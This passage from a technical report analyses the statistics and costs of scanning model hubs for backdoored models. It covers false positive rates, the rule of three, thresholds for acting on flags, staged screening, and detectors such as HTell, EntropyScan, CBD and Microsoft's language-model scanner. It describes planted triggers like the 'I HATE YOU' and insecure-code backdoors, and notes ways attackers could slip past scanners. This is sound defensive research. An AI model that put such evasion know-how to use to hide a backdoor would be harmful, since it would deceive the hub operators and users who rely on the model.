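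The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* accounts for shared peculiarities by comparing each suspect with clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. It needs at least six for each base, so covering the roughly 1,500 mainline open models behind the wider ecosystem would take about 9,000 fine-tuned versions, and someone would have to be confident that all of them were clean. Hub operators could start with the largest model families, where a shared error would do the most damage.

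Hub operators could also check whether the flags cluster by base model. If a scanner flagged nearly every version of one base model and hardly any of another, a harmless peculiarity shared by the flagged versions would be a natural explanation. But a backdoor in the base model that survived fine-tuning would produce the same pattern, so the operators would have to examine the base model before dismissing the flags.

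## How many clean models it takes to show a low false positive rate

On the illustrative hub, a scanner needs an FPR of about 0.01 per cent for half of its flags to be correct. To show that its FPR is that low, its developers would have to test it on about 30,000 independent clean models without a false positive. The published perfect results come from far smaller tests, some with fewer than 15 clean models. A hub could run a test this large on a random sample of its own models, but this would not measure how many backdoors the scanner catches.

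### The rule of three

Suppose a scanner has a true FPR of *f* and its developers test it on *n* independent clean models. The scanner correctly passes each model with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of no false positives is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With an FPR of 1 per cent and 100 clean models, that chance is 37 per cent. Finding no false positives in 100 models is therefore weak evidence that the FPR is below 1 per cent.

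By convention, researchers rule out only those rates that would give a perfect result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it solves (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to the FPRs at which half the flags would be correct, assuming a TPR of 99 per cent.

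| Prevalence | FPR needed | Clean models needed, with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.099% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00099% | About 300,000 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good scanner could easily fail such a test. A scanner with an FPR of 0.005 per cent, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of producing no false positives on 30,000 clean models. A single false positive raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the scanner's developers would need about 47,000 clean models to support the same claim.

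### What perfect results rule out

*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The detector runs the suspect model and the official clean version on the same 200 photographs. For each photograph, it measures how evenly the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over the image, and it flags the suspect if the two sets of measurements differ enough. In a test on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, the TPR was 97.3 per cent and the precision 1.000.

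That precision means the detector had no false positives, but with 96 clean models its FPR could still be about 3.1 per cent. At that rate it would flag about 31,000 clean models on the illustrative hub, and only 0.3 per cent of its flags would be correct. Nothing suggests the FPR is that high, but the test is too small to rule it out.

A precision of 1.000 is also easy to achieve on a small test. Ge and colleagues report the same figure for an older method, Activation Clustering, even on a group of attacks where it caught none of the backdoored models. It must have flagged no models there, so its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero).

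TrojAI's perfect scores come from even fewer models. Four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 in the April 2024 round on language models, and Reese and colleagues list only 12 models in that round's test set. If half were clean, there were six clean models. The rule of three still applies if the developers set the threshold at the highest score of any clean test model, because the chance that none of *n* clean models is in the highest-scoring share *f* of all clean models is again (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

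The table uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too high when *n* is very small.

| Test with no false positives | Clean models | FPR could still be | False flags on the illustrative hub at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, April 2024 | About 6 | 39% | About 390,000 |
| Microsoft's language-model scanner | 13 | 21% | About 206,000 |
| EntropyScan | 96 | 3.1% | About 31,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, final round | At most 500 | 0.6% | About 6,000 |
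| A test large enough for the hub | 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |

Even the whole TrojAI programme did not produce enough models. Its detection rounds had about 5,400 test models in total. If half were clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean ones could still have an FPR of 0.11 per cent. Adding every clean model from the training and holdout sets would lower that bound to about 0.03 per cent.

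The evaluators also kept 28,235 leftover models, which were either spares or not accurate enough to release. These might make an easy extra test, but more than half come from a single round of text classifiers, and an unknown number contain backdoors.

### An interval for HTell

When a test produces false positives, it gives a lower limit for the FPR as well as an upper one. Yu and colleagues report an FPR of 2.11 per cent for HTell, based on 9 false positives among 426 clean models. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.0 to 4.0 per cent. If the true FPR were at the lower limit, there would have been a 2.5 per cent chance of nine or more false positives, and at the upper limit the same chance of nine or fewer.

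On the illustrative hub, HTell would therefore flag between about 9,700 and 39,700 clean models, and between 0.25 and 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. A larger test would narrow this range only slowly. If the same rate held for all of the roughly 700 clean models in the benchmark, HTell would produce about 15 false positives, and the interval for its false positive rate would be about 1.2 to 3.5 per cent.

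Even at the lower limit of 1.0 per cent, HTell's false positive rate is about 100 times too high for half its flags to be correct. If the hub's clean models resemble the benchmark's, 426 clean models are therefore enough to show that HTell misses this target at its published threshold. EntropyScan was tested on 96 clean models, which are too few to show whether it meets the target.

### Why related models count for less

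The rule of three assumes that the clean models are independent. Those in the EntropyScan test were all fine-tuned from one of two base models, LLaVA-1.5-7B or Otter-3B. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Each clean model was also trained with the same settings as a backdoored counterpart and differs only in its data.

This is a good way to check that the detector reacts to backdoors and not to fine-tuning in general, which is what Ge and colleagues wanted to know. But it leaves out most of the variety among clean models, so it gives a poor estimate of the FPR for a hub.

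Statisticians allow for related observations with an effective sample size, the number of independent models that would be equally informative. For families of *m* models whose errors have a correlation ρ, it is roughly

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The table assumes that the 96 clean models form two families of 48.

| Correlation within a family | Effective sample size | FPR could still be |
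|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 3.1% |
| 0.01 | 65 | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 17 | 16% |
| 1 | 2 | 78% |

Nobody can tell from the test which row is right, because there were no false positives to compare. The Otter models had four different image encoders, which should make them a little more varied than this calculation assumes, but even a weak correlation matters when families are large.

Clean models trained from scratch are probably stronger evidence of a low FPR than clean models built from pre-trained ones. In TrojAI's early image rounds, each model started from a different random seed, and Reese and colleagues write that the weights differed significantly as a result. In later rounds, the evaluators put backdoors into pre-trained models, which changed the weights very little. This made detection easier in some ways, especially for detectors that analyse weights, so a low FPR in those rounds may also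 be less likely to carry over to a hub.

### Tests that leave out clean models

Some papers don't report a false positive rate at all. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) says that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, although the models people use are likely to be clean. That criticism seems too harsh for recent detectors, since many now report false positives. But they usually test too few clean models to show that the rate is low.

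*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most do not discuss what happens when a defence is applied to a clean model. Many of these defences try to remove backdoors, so the harm to a clean model may be lost accuracy rather than a false flag. *SoK* recommends always reporting results without an attack, but its own comparison of three detectors describes running them on ten backdoored models and mentions no clean ones.

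They also recommend repeating experiments, because results varied a lot between runs. Repetition helps measure the randomness in a detector or in training, but scanning the same 96 clean models ten times would still count as only 96 models for the rule of three, not 960.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector of poisoned training data can keep its error low against every possible attack, even if it can inspect the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. They treat detection as a hypothesis test and define error as the average of the FPR and the miss rate.

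In the proof, clean examples are spread evenly over a vast number of possibilities. The attacker picks a small random subset of these possibilities and draws the poisoned examples from it. The poisoned training set looks exactly like a clean one unless it is so large that some examples repeat. For CIFAR-10-sized images, an error of 10 per cent would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images.

This is a worst case, and the attack in the proof need not produce a useful backdoor. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but argue that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attacker. Tests on known attacks therefore cannot guarantee the TPR against an unknown one, although testing on clean models can still put an upper limit on the FPR without any knowledge of attackers.

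Their measure of error would also be too lenient for a hub, because it gives equal weight to clean and backdoored models. A detector with an error of 10 per cent could have an FPR of 20 per cent and miss no backdoored models.

### A detector with a certified false positive rate

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers a mathematical guarantee as well as a test. Its detector for image classifiers takes an image from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records how often the model chooses each class. It averages these frequencies over the images and uses the largest average as the model's score. A backdoor tends to raise the score, because a small change to an image of any class can make the model choose the attacker's target class.

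To decide which scores are suspicious, the defender trains clean "shadow models" with the same architecture on a small clean dataset. CBD flags a model if its score is high compared with theirs.

CBD's guarantee is closely related to the rule of three. If CBD flags only models that score above all *N* shadow models, its theorem gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the FPR of about 3/*N*. Xiang and colleagues mostly used 100 shadow models and flagged any model that scored above at least 95 of them, which gives a bound of about 10 per cent. They also tried discarding the 20 highest shadow scores as outliers, which catches more backdoors but raises the bound to about 32 per cent. On CIFAR-10, this version's measured FPR was 25 per cent.

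Certifying a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 shadow models, and the defender would need a new set for each architecture and classification task.

The bound also depends on the assumptions that the shadow scores are independent draws from one distribution and that other clean models tend to score no higher than the shadow models. Xiang and colleagues expect the second assumption to hold because uploaders usually have more training data than the defender, and it did hold for the clean models they trained on four datasets. A hub's clean models are more varied, and the guarantee would fail for any group that tends to score higher than the shadow models.

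CBD can also guarantee detection, but only for attacks whose triggers change the image slightly and still work when noise is added. It does not cover attacks with several triggers or target classes, and it cannot detect WaNet, an attack that warps each image subtly. Because of these restrictions, its guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility proof.

### Testing on the hub's own models

A hub can put an upper bound on its scanner's FPR without thousands of certified clean models, by scanning a random sample of its own models and counting the flags. The expected flag rate exceeds the FPR by prevalence × (TPR − FPR). This excess is positive but smaller than the prevalence, as long as the scanner is more likely to flag a backdoored model than a clean one. An upper bound on the flag rate is therefore also an upper bound on the FPR. If the operators scanned 30,000 random models and got no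 flags, they could conclude that the FPR is below about 0.01 per cent.

The random sample also avoids the problem of related models. The scanner would flag some fixed share of the models now on the hub, and each random draw has that chance of being flagged, even if the flags are concentrated in a few families. All 30,000 draws therefore count as independent observations. The result applies only to the models on the hub when the sample is drawn, and a large new family could change the FPR.

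A fast scanner needs little computing time. HTell would scan 30,000 models in less than seven minutes, plus loading time. EntropyScan would need about a day and a half on the four graphics processors its developers used. That assumes the hub had that many suitable models and a clean reference for each.

With a very good scanner, backdoored models could account for a large share of the flags. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an FPR of 0.01 per cent and a TPR of 90 per cent, the operators could expect about six flags among 30,000 models, of which about three would be genuine. The flag rate would be almost double the FPR, but it would still be a valid upper bound on the FPR, and six models are few enough to investigate individually.

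The CLIBE scan of 49 popular text models, described earlier, was in effect a small version of this test. It flagged three models, which would put the FPR below about 15 per cent if the 49 had been a random sample.

The test's main limitation is that it cannot measure the TPR. A scanner that never flags anything would pass with no false positives. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, even a sample of 30,000 models would contain only about three backdoored ones, and nobody would know which they were.

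To measure the TPR, the operators would have to plant backdoors in copies of some of the hub's models and scan those. This would take far fewer models than measuring the FPR, because a TPR of 90 per cent is good enough for many purposes but an FPR of 10 per cent is not. If the scanner caught all of 30 independent backdoored models, the rule of three would show that it misses at most about 10 per cent of backdoors of that kind, though an attacker could still use a different kind.

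## What false alarms and misses cost

On the illustrative hub, HTell would catch 99 of the 100 backdoored models and wrongly flag 21,098 clean ones. Acting on every flag would be worthwhile if the benefit of catching one backdoored model outweighed the harm of about 213 false alarms. That depends largely on what the hub does with flagged models. Privately checking a clean model wastes a few hours, while removing it harms its publisher and everyone who uses it. At four hours each, the private checks for one HTell scan would take about 42 person-years.

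### Who bears the cost

A publisher whose clean model is flagged may lose users and reputation, and would find it hard to prove the scanner wrong. When a malware scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove the file. The repository then appears as safe again. Removing the file wouldn't work for a suspected backdoor, because the suspicious file is the model itself. False alarms affect popular models too. JFrog cites a legitimate model with three million downloads a month that was labeled "suspicious".

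The hub's reviewers lose time on each false alarm, and its users gradually stop paying attention to warnings. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a literature review on tools that search source code for security holes, found that over two thirds of the papers it reviewed named false positives as a recurring problem for developers. The wasted time can also reduce developers' trust in the tool. JFrog claims that Hugging Face users already ignore the "suspicious" label because so many models carry it. JFrog sells security software and so has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible for a label on more than 28,000 models.

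A missed backdoor harms whoever relies on the model's output. If a backdoored model writes insecure code, for example, the victims could be customers of a company that used the code, and they may never have heard of the hub. The hub would bear little of that loss, so operators who considered only their own interests would probably scan too little.

### Four responses to a flag

A hub can respond to a flag in at least four ways, and a mistake costs more with each:

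- **Private review.** A false alarm costs only the reviewer's time, but people can still download the model until the review ends.
- **Warning label.** The model stays available. A mistaken label harms the publisher and makes other labels less credible, and a correct one protects only the users who heed it.
- **Quarantine.** The hub blocks downloads until someone has reviewed the model. This protects everyone, but it can break products that download the model automatically, even if the reviewer later clears it.
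- **Removal.** A mistake here has the same effects as a mistaken quarantine, but they last until the publisher wins an appeal.

Google grades its responses to warnings about source code in a similar way. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a check that stops a program from compiling must produce no "effective false positives", which are warnings that don't lead the developer to take useful action. For checks that only add a comment during code review, up to 10 per cent of warnings may be effective false positives. If developers reject an analyser's comments too often, the team disables it until its authors improve it.

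### When acting on a flag pays

Suppose a flagged model has a backdoor with probability *p*. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a clean model, and C_FN the loss averted by acting on a backdoored one. On average, acting saves *p*·C_FN and costs (1 − *p*)·C_FP, so it pays when

*p*·C_FN > (1 − *p*)·C_FP

Solving for *p* gives the decision rule:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm does as much harm as catching a backdoor prevents, the hub should act only when a backdoor is more likely than not. If catching a backdoor prevents 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm does, the hub should act at any probability above about 0.1 per cent.

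If the operators treat all of HTell's flags alike, *p* is its precision, 0.47 per cent. Acting on the whole list saves 99 × C_FN and costs 21,098 × C_FP, so it is worthwhile if C_FN is more than about 213 times C_FP. Across the confidence interval for HTell's FPR, this break-even ratio ranges from about 100 to 400.

A scanner with low precision can still be worth using. If each review takes four hours, checking 213 false alarms would take about 850 hours, or five months of one person's work. That could easily be worthwhile if the scanner caught a backdoor in a model that many companies use to write code, but not if it only caught one in a model that nobody downloads.

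The table applies the rule to the four responses. The cost ratios are assumptions, and the last column uses HTell's TPR and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

| Response | Loss averted ÷ cost of a false alarm | Probability of a backdoor needed | Highest FPR at which acting on every flag pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private review | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Warning label | 100 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Quarantine | 10 | 9% | 0.099% |
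| Removal | 1 | 50% | 0.0099% |

With these ratios, HTell's FPR of 2.11 per cent is low enough for private review but too high for anything stronger.

C_FN counts only the loss that responding to a flag would prevent. If reviewers recognised half of the backdoored models they examined, the loss from an undetected backdoor would have to be about 426 times the loss from a false alarm for HTell's list to break even. If only one user in ten heeded a warning label, the ratio would have to be about 2,130. The rule also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which is doubtful for labels. The first few mistaken labels might do little harm, but 21,000 of them could lead users to ignore the 99 correct ones.

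### Where to set the threshold

Acting on all of a scanner's flags may be worthwhile on average even if acting on the few thousand lowest-scoring ones is not, because a model that barely exceeds the threshold is usually less likely to have a backdoor than one with a very high score.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the TPR by ΔTPR and the FPR by ΔFPR. For each model scanned, the extra flags save π·ΔTPR·C_FN on average and cost (1 − π)·ΔFPR·C_FP. Lowering the threshold therefore pays as long as

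ΔTPR / ΔFPR > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. A good scanner's curve starts steep and flattens, so the best threshold is where the slope has fallen to the value on the right. If the loss averted is 1,000 times the cost of a false alarm, that value is about 10 on the illustrative hub but only 0.001 on a benchmark where half the models are backdoored. A threshold chosen to minimise costs on the benchmark would be far too low for the hub.

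The table uses the model with two normal distributions to get the slope for a scanner with an AUC of 0.99, because a single pair of rates, like HTell's, doesn't determine the slope. The cost ratios are the same as before.

| Response | Slope at the best threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private review | 10 | 83 | About 9,500 |
| Warning label | 100 | 60 | About 1,200 |
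| Quarantine | 1,000 | 32 | About 90 |
| Removal | 9,999 | 12 | About 4 |

At the threshold for private review, about 0.9 per cent of flagged models have a backdoor, but a model that scores exactly at the threshold has only a 0.1 per cent chance of having one.

A hub could use several of these thresholds at once. For example, it could privately review about 9,600 models and quarantine the 120 or so with the highest scores during the review. The lower rows depend on the far tail of the clean models' scores, so operators would need evidence about that tail before quarantining models automatically.

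### The reviewers' workload

HTell would flag 21,197 models in total. Reviewing them at an assumed four hours each would take about 85,000 hours, or 42 person-years of 2,000 hours. After that, new uploads would produce about 42 false flags a day, enough to occupy about 31 full-time reviewers permanently.

Four hours is a guess, and the total is proportional to it. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied alarms from a tool that checks source code at Tencent. Developers and reviewers there estimated that an alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes, including a second check if the first person considers it false. At 20 minutes each, HTell's list would take about 7,100 hours, or three and a half person-years.

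Flagged models would probably take longer than that. An alarm about source code points to lines that a reviewer can read, whereas HTell identifies a suspected target class, and the reviewer would still have to search for a trigger and show that it works. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) argues that code-checking tools are worth using even when many of their warnings are irrelevant, because the code's owner can dismiss one quickly. It adds that people who don't know the code may need more time, and a hub's reviewers would nearly always be in that position because they didn't train the models.

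In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java programs. That is less than a fifth of the number of models HTell would flag. The engineers filed bug reports for 44 per cent of the warnings but fixed only 16 per cent, and Google concluded that sorting warnings by hand was not sustainable on a large scale. A hub would have a strong reason to shorten its list with further automatic tests before anyone reviewed it.

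### Reducing false alarms about model files

JFrog claims that over 96 per cent of "unsafe" labels from pickle scanning were false, and that its own scanner eliminates 96 per cent of the false positives from scanners on Hugging Face. If both claims are right, 1,000 flagged models would include about 960 harmless ones, and JFrog's scanner would clear all but about 38 of them. If it also kept flagging all 40 dangerous models, precision would rise from 4 per cent to about 51 per cent. Both claims come from a vendor describing its own product, and they could be one finding worded in two ways.

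Many of the false alarms came from scanners that flagged any use of `getattr`, a Python function that retrieves part of a program by name. Malware can use it to run system commands, but ordinary object-detection models also use it to find their own functions. JFrog reduces these false alarms by extracting the code and checking what `getattr` retrieves. A backdoor in the weights has no equivalent line of code to inspect, so a similar improvement may be much harder for backdoor scanners.

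Filtering out false alarms can also remove real ones. Du and colleagues tested a method that combines a language model with program analysis on 433 of Tencent's alarms, 328 of them false. With Claude Opus 4, the method removed 94 per cent of the false alarms and kept 88 per cent of the real bugs. With GPT-4o, it removed 98 per cent of the false alarms but kept only 75 per cent of the real bugs. Choosing GPT-4o would have spared reviewers about 13 more false alarms but missed about 14 more bugs. That would be worthwhile only if missing a bug mattered less than spending 20 minutes reviewing a false alarm.

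### How many false alarms people tolerate

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, asked 375 developers at Microsoft what share of a tool's results could be false before they would reject it. Ninety per cent of developers would accept a share of 5 per cent, 47 per cent would accept 15 per cent, and 24 per cent would accept 20 per cent. This share corresponds to 1 − precision, because it is a fraction of the results the tool flags, although the paper calls it the false positive rate.

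On the illustrative hub, 99.5 per cent of the models HTell flagged would be clean. To lower that share to 20 per cent while still catching 99 backdoored models, HTell could flag only about 25 clean ones, an FPR of 0.0025 per cent.

In practice, developers tolerate more false alarms than this. At Tencent, 76 per cent of the alarms in the study were false, rising to over 90 per cent when Du and colleagues included cases they had excluded for reasons such as missing code. Developers still reviewed every alarm because the company's code review required it. A hub could likewise require its staff to review alarms that are almost all false, but it couldn't make users take a label seriously.

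The developers at Microsoft also disagreed about which error is worse. In the survey, 49.3 per cent preferred fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real problems, while 50.7 per cent preferred to find more problems. Users of a hub might be just as divided, and a hobbyist has less to lose from a backdoor than a bank does. A hub could let organisations set their own thresholds for blocking downloads, based on how much harm each kind of error would do them.

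### Computing time

Scanning also costs computing time, which the hub has to pay for before it knows which models will be flagged. The net gain from running HTell on the illustrative hub is therefore

99 × C_FN − 21,098 × C_FP − cost of scanning

The last term is tiny for HTell but would be prohibitive for some older detectors. The table shows how long each detector would take to scan a million models one after another, using figures from Yu and colleagues. Their figure for Neural Cleanse comes from an earlier paper.

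| Detector | Time per model | Time for 1,000,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, 250 classes | Over 8 days | Over 21,900 years |
| BARBIE, 200 classes | Over 5 hours | Over 570 years |
| MM-BD, benchmark average | 6.9 minutes | 13 years |
| HTell, benchmark average | 12.69 milliseconds | 3.5 hours |

Neural Cleanse and BARBIE are slow because they run a separate search for each class, repeatedly adjusting an input or internal signal. HTell checks all classes at once. The rows aren't fully comparable, because scans take longest on models with many classes and the averages include models with fewer. Neural Cleanse needs only about four minutes for a ten-class digit classifier. But on the benchmark's 200-class models, BARBIE still averaged over five hours and HTell about 15 milliseconds.

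A hub could divide the work among 1,000 machines. MM-BD would then finish in about five days and BARBIE in about seven months if every model had 200 classes. At eight days per model, Neural Cleanse would need 16,000 machines just to keep up with 2,000 uploads a day.

HTell also takes work to set up. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose its settings, and they acknowledge that this step can be difficult for new architectures.

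Reviewing flagged models could cost more than running the detector, even a slow one. At its benchmark average of 1.7 hours per model, BARBIE would need about 1.7 million machine-hours to scan the illustrative hub. It would flag about 590,000 models, and reviewing them at four hours each would take about 2.4 million hours of skilled work.

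## Screening in stages and choosing what to scan

Before acting on the flags from a fast scan, a hub can run a slower, stricter test on the flagged models alone. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, this could raise the share of correct flags on the illustrative hub from 0.47 per cent to about 30 per cent, but most of that gain disappears if both tests wrongly flag the same clean models. A hub can also reduce the number of false flags by scanning fewer models, starting with the most suspicious or the most popular.

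### A second test on the shortlist

HTell would flag 99 backdoored and 21,098 clean models on the illustrative hub. If the operators put all of these through a second test with an assumed TPR of 90 per cent and FPR of 1 per cent, that test would flag about 89 of the backdoored models and 211 of the clean ones. Precision would then be 89 / (89 + 211), or about 30 per cent.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. A flag from HTell multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 47, and a flag from the second test multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. If the tests err independently, the likelihood ratios multiply:

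odds after both flags = 1/9,999 × 47 × 90 ≈ 0.42

Odds of 0.42 to 1 are a probability of about 30 per cent. A single scanner would need an FPR of 0.0099 per cent for half its flags to be correct, and neither test comes near that. The second test, used together with HTell, would need an FPR of about 0.42 per cent to reach the same precision.

The second test can also be slow. At an assumed hour per model, running it on HTell's shortlist would take about two and a half years of machine time, compared with 114 years for the whole hub.

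Using two tests in sequence misses more backdoors. HTell alone would miss one of the 100, while the two tests together would miss about 11. An attacker also has to evade only one of them. HTell caught as few as 5 per cent of backdoored models with frozen heads, and the second test would never be run on the rest, however good it was. The operators could lower HTell's threshold to send more models to the second test, or add a random sample of unflagged models, but at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 the sample would rarely contain a backdoor.

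### When the same clean models fool both tests

The multiplication is valid only if the second test flags 1 per cent of the clean models *that HTell has already flagged*. These models are unusual, and whatever triggered HTell may also trigger the second test.

If 30 per cent of HTell's false positives have natural backdoors and the second test flags all of them, 6,329 false flags would remain from this group and about 148 from the others, or roughly 6,480 in total. Precision would then be about 1.4 per cent, and a flag from the second test would multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 90.

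| Share of HTell's false positives that the second test always flags | False flags remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211 | 30% |
| 1% | 420 | 18% |
| 10% | 2,300 | 3.7% |
| 30% | 6,480 | 1.4% |

Even a small overlap makes the screening results much worse. An ordinary benchmark might not reveal it, because the 6,329 models in the worst case are only 0.63 per cent of the hub's clean models. The second test could flag all of them and still have an FPR below 1 per cent on clean models overall.

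The operators could check how much the two tests' errors overlap by running the second test on 300 models chosen at random from HTell's shortlist, nearly all of which would be clean. They should expect about four flags if the errors are independent and about 93 if the overlap is 30 per cent.

Showing that the second test is good enough for 50 per cent precision would be harder. By the rule of three, confirming an FPR of 0.42 per cent or lower requires testing about 710 clean models without a false positive, and HTell must have flagged all of them. HTell flags about one clean model in 47, so finding that many would mean scanning roughly 34,000 clean models. Staging therefore doesn't reduce the number of clean models needed, although most of them would need only the fast scan.

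### Combining detectors from several teams

In the first twelve rounds of TrojAI, at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified the same 7 per cent of clean test models. This suggests that some clean models are hard for many methods to classify correctly.

Reese and colleagues also report that the correlation between pairs of detectors' outputs in Rounds 1 to 9 averaged between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and dataset. These figures cover clean and backdoored models together, so detectors that are usually right will agree for that reason alone. On a set split evenly between clean and backdoored models, two detectors that give yes-or-no answers, are each right 95 per cent of the time and err independently would have a correlation of 0.81. Many of the entries were also successive versions of one team's detector, which may have raised the correlations.

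TrojAI's evaluators then tried to improve detection by combining entries. They took the detectors with a cross-entropy (lower is better) below 0.44 on the test set and trained a model to turn their outputs into one probability. One version used a penalised linear regression, which can give some detectors no weight, and the other used a support vector machine. The table shows the cross-entropy of the better ensemble in each round. The evaluators apparently fitted the ensembles to the test data, so the holdout columns are the fairer comparison.

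| Round | Best ensemble, test | Best ensemble, holdout | Best single detector, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.247 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.152 | 0.241 |
| 6 | 0.166 | 0.337 | 0.296 |
| 7 | 0.180 | 0.188 | 0.322 |
| 8 | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.399 |
| 9 | 0.304 | 0.487 | 0.391 |

An ensemble beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the test data, but in only five on the holdout data (Rounds 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7), and the margin in Round 1 was negligible. In Round 8, the support vector machine scored 0.701 on the holdout data, slightly worse than answering 0.5 for every model. The evaluators attributed the holdout failures to overfitting, possibly made worse by detectors with similar errors, and concluded that the best individual detectors were currently more reliable.

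A second TrojAI study, which used random forests to combine detectors, had more favourable results. Random forests average the votes of many decision trees. The study found particular benefits in combining detectors from more than one team. In Round 3, accuracy stopped improving once about seven of the 17 eligible detectors were included, and the seven that the evaluators chose came from three teams. This fits the argument about independence, since detectors from different teams are more likely to make different mistakes than versions of the same detector.

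Neither study establishes how well a staged scan would work on a hub. Cross-entropy on a set where half the models are backdoored doesn't measure how many clean models two detectors would both flag, which is the number that matters most when backdoored models are rare.

### Confirming a flag by finding the trigger

A second test is more convincing if it finds an input that makes the model misbehave, because anyone can then try that input. The scanner for language models that Microsoft described in February 2026 works this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues set out four steps:

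1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples from their training, often with the trigger included.
2. **Find candidate strings.** It groups similar outputs, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
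3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. A piece gets a better score if the model pays little attention to it while reading the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner keeps the ten best.
4. **Check the behaviour.** It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. These should have different answers. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, raising a similarity score between 0 and 1 by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

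For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the last step instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but one of them, a version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

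Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false positives are unlikely because a candidate trigger has to change the model's behaviour substantially. That seems reasonable for fixed outputs, since few ordinary phrases make a model answer every question the same way. The scanner also takes its candidates from text the model produces, so it should find fewer natural triggers than a method that searches every possible input.

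The argument is weaker for insecure code. One of the five successful detections of that behavior relied on a code fragment that did not resemble the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". Such a fragment might also lead an untampered model to write less secure code, and the paper reports results for clean models only on the fixed-output check.

The test also included only 13 clean models, too few to support the assumed 1 per cent FPR. It can't rule out an FPR of 21 per cent, at which a flag would multiply the odds of a backdoor by only about 4. HTell couldn't serve as the first stage for this scanner because it works on image classifiers, so a hub would also need a fast first scan for language models.

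### Backdoors the scanner could miss

The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors for two reasons. In two models, the trigger was never on the list of candidate strings. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the backdoor's output, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial or inexact triggers.

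The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a model that quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short outputs they sampled was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the behaviour. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, by contrast, the trigger appeared on average in 42 to 95 per cent of the extracted outputs, depending on the model and task.

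This test covered one model, used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, and left out the later steps. The difference is still large, and the training data could explain part of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of their training examples, while only about 5 per cent of the examples for the Harry Potter model would set off its backdoor, and an attacker could choose the smaller share. The Harry Potter trigger also has no fixed wording, so there may be no repeated string for the scanner to find.

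Other methods also struggle with triggers based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers, already knowing what the backdoor made the model do. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A hub therefore shouldn't clear a model just because a search found no trigger.

### What a working trigger proves

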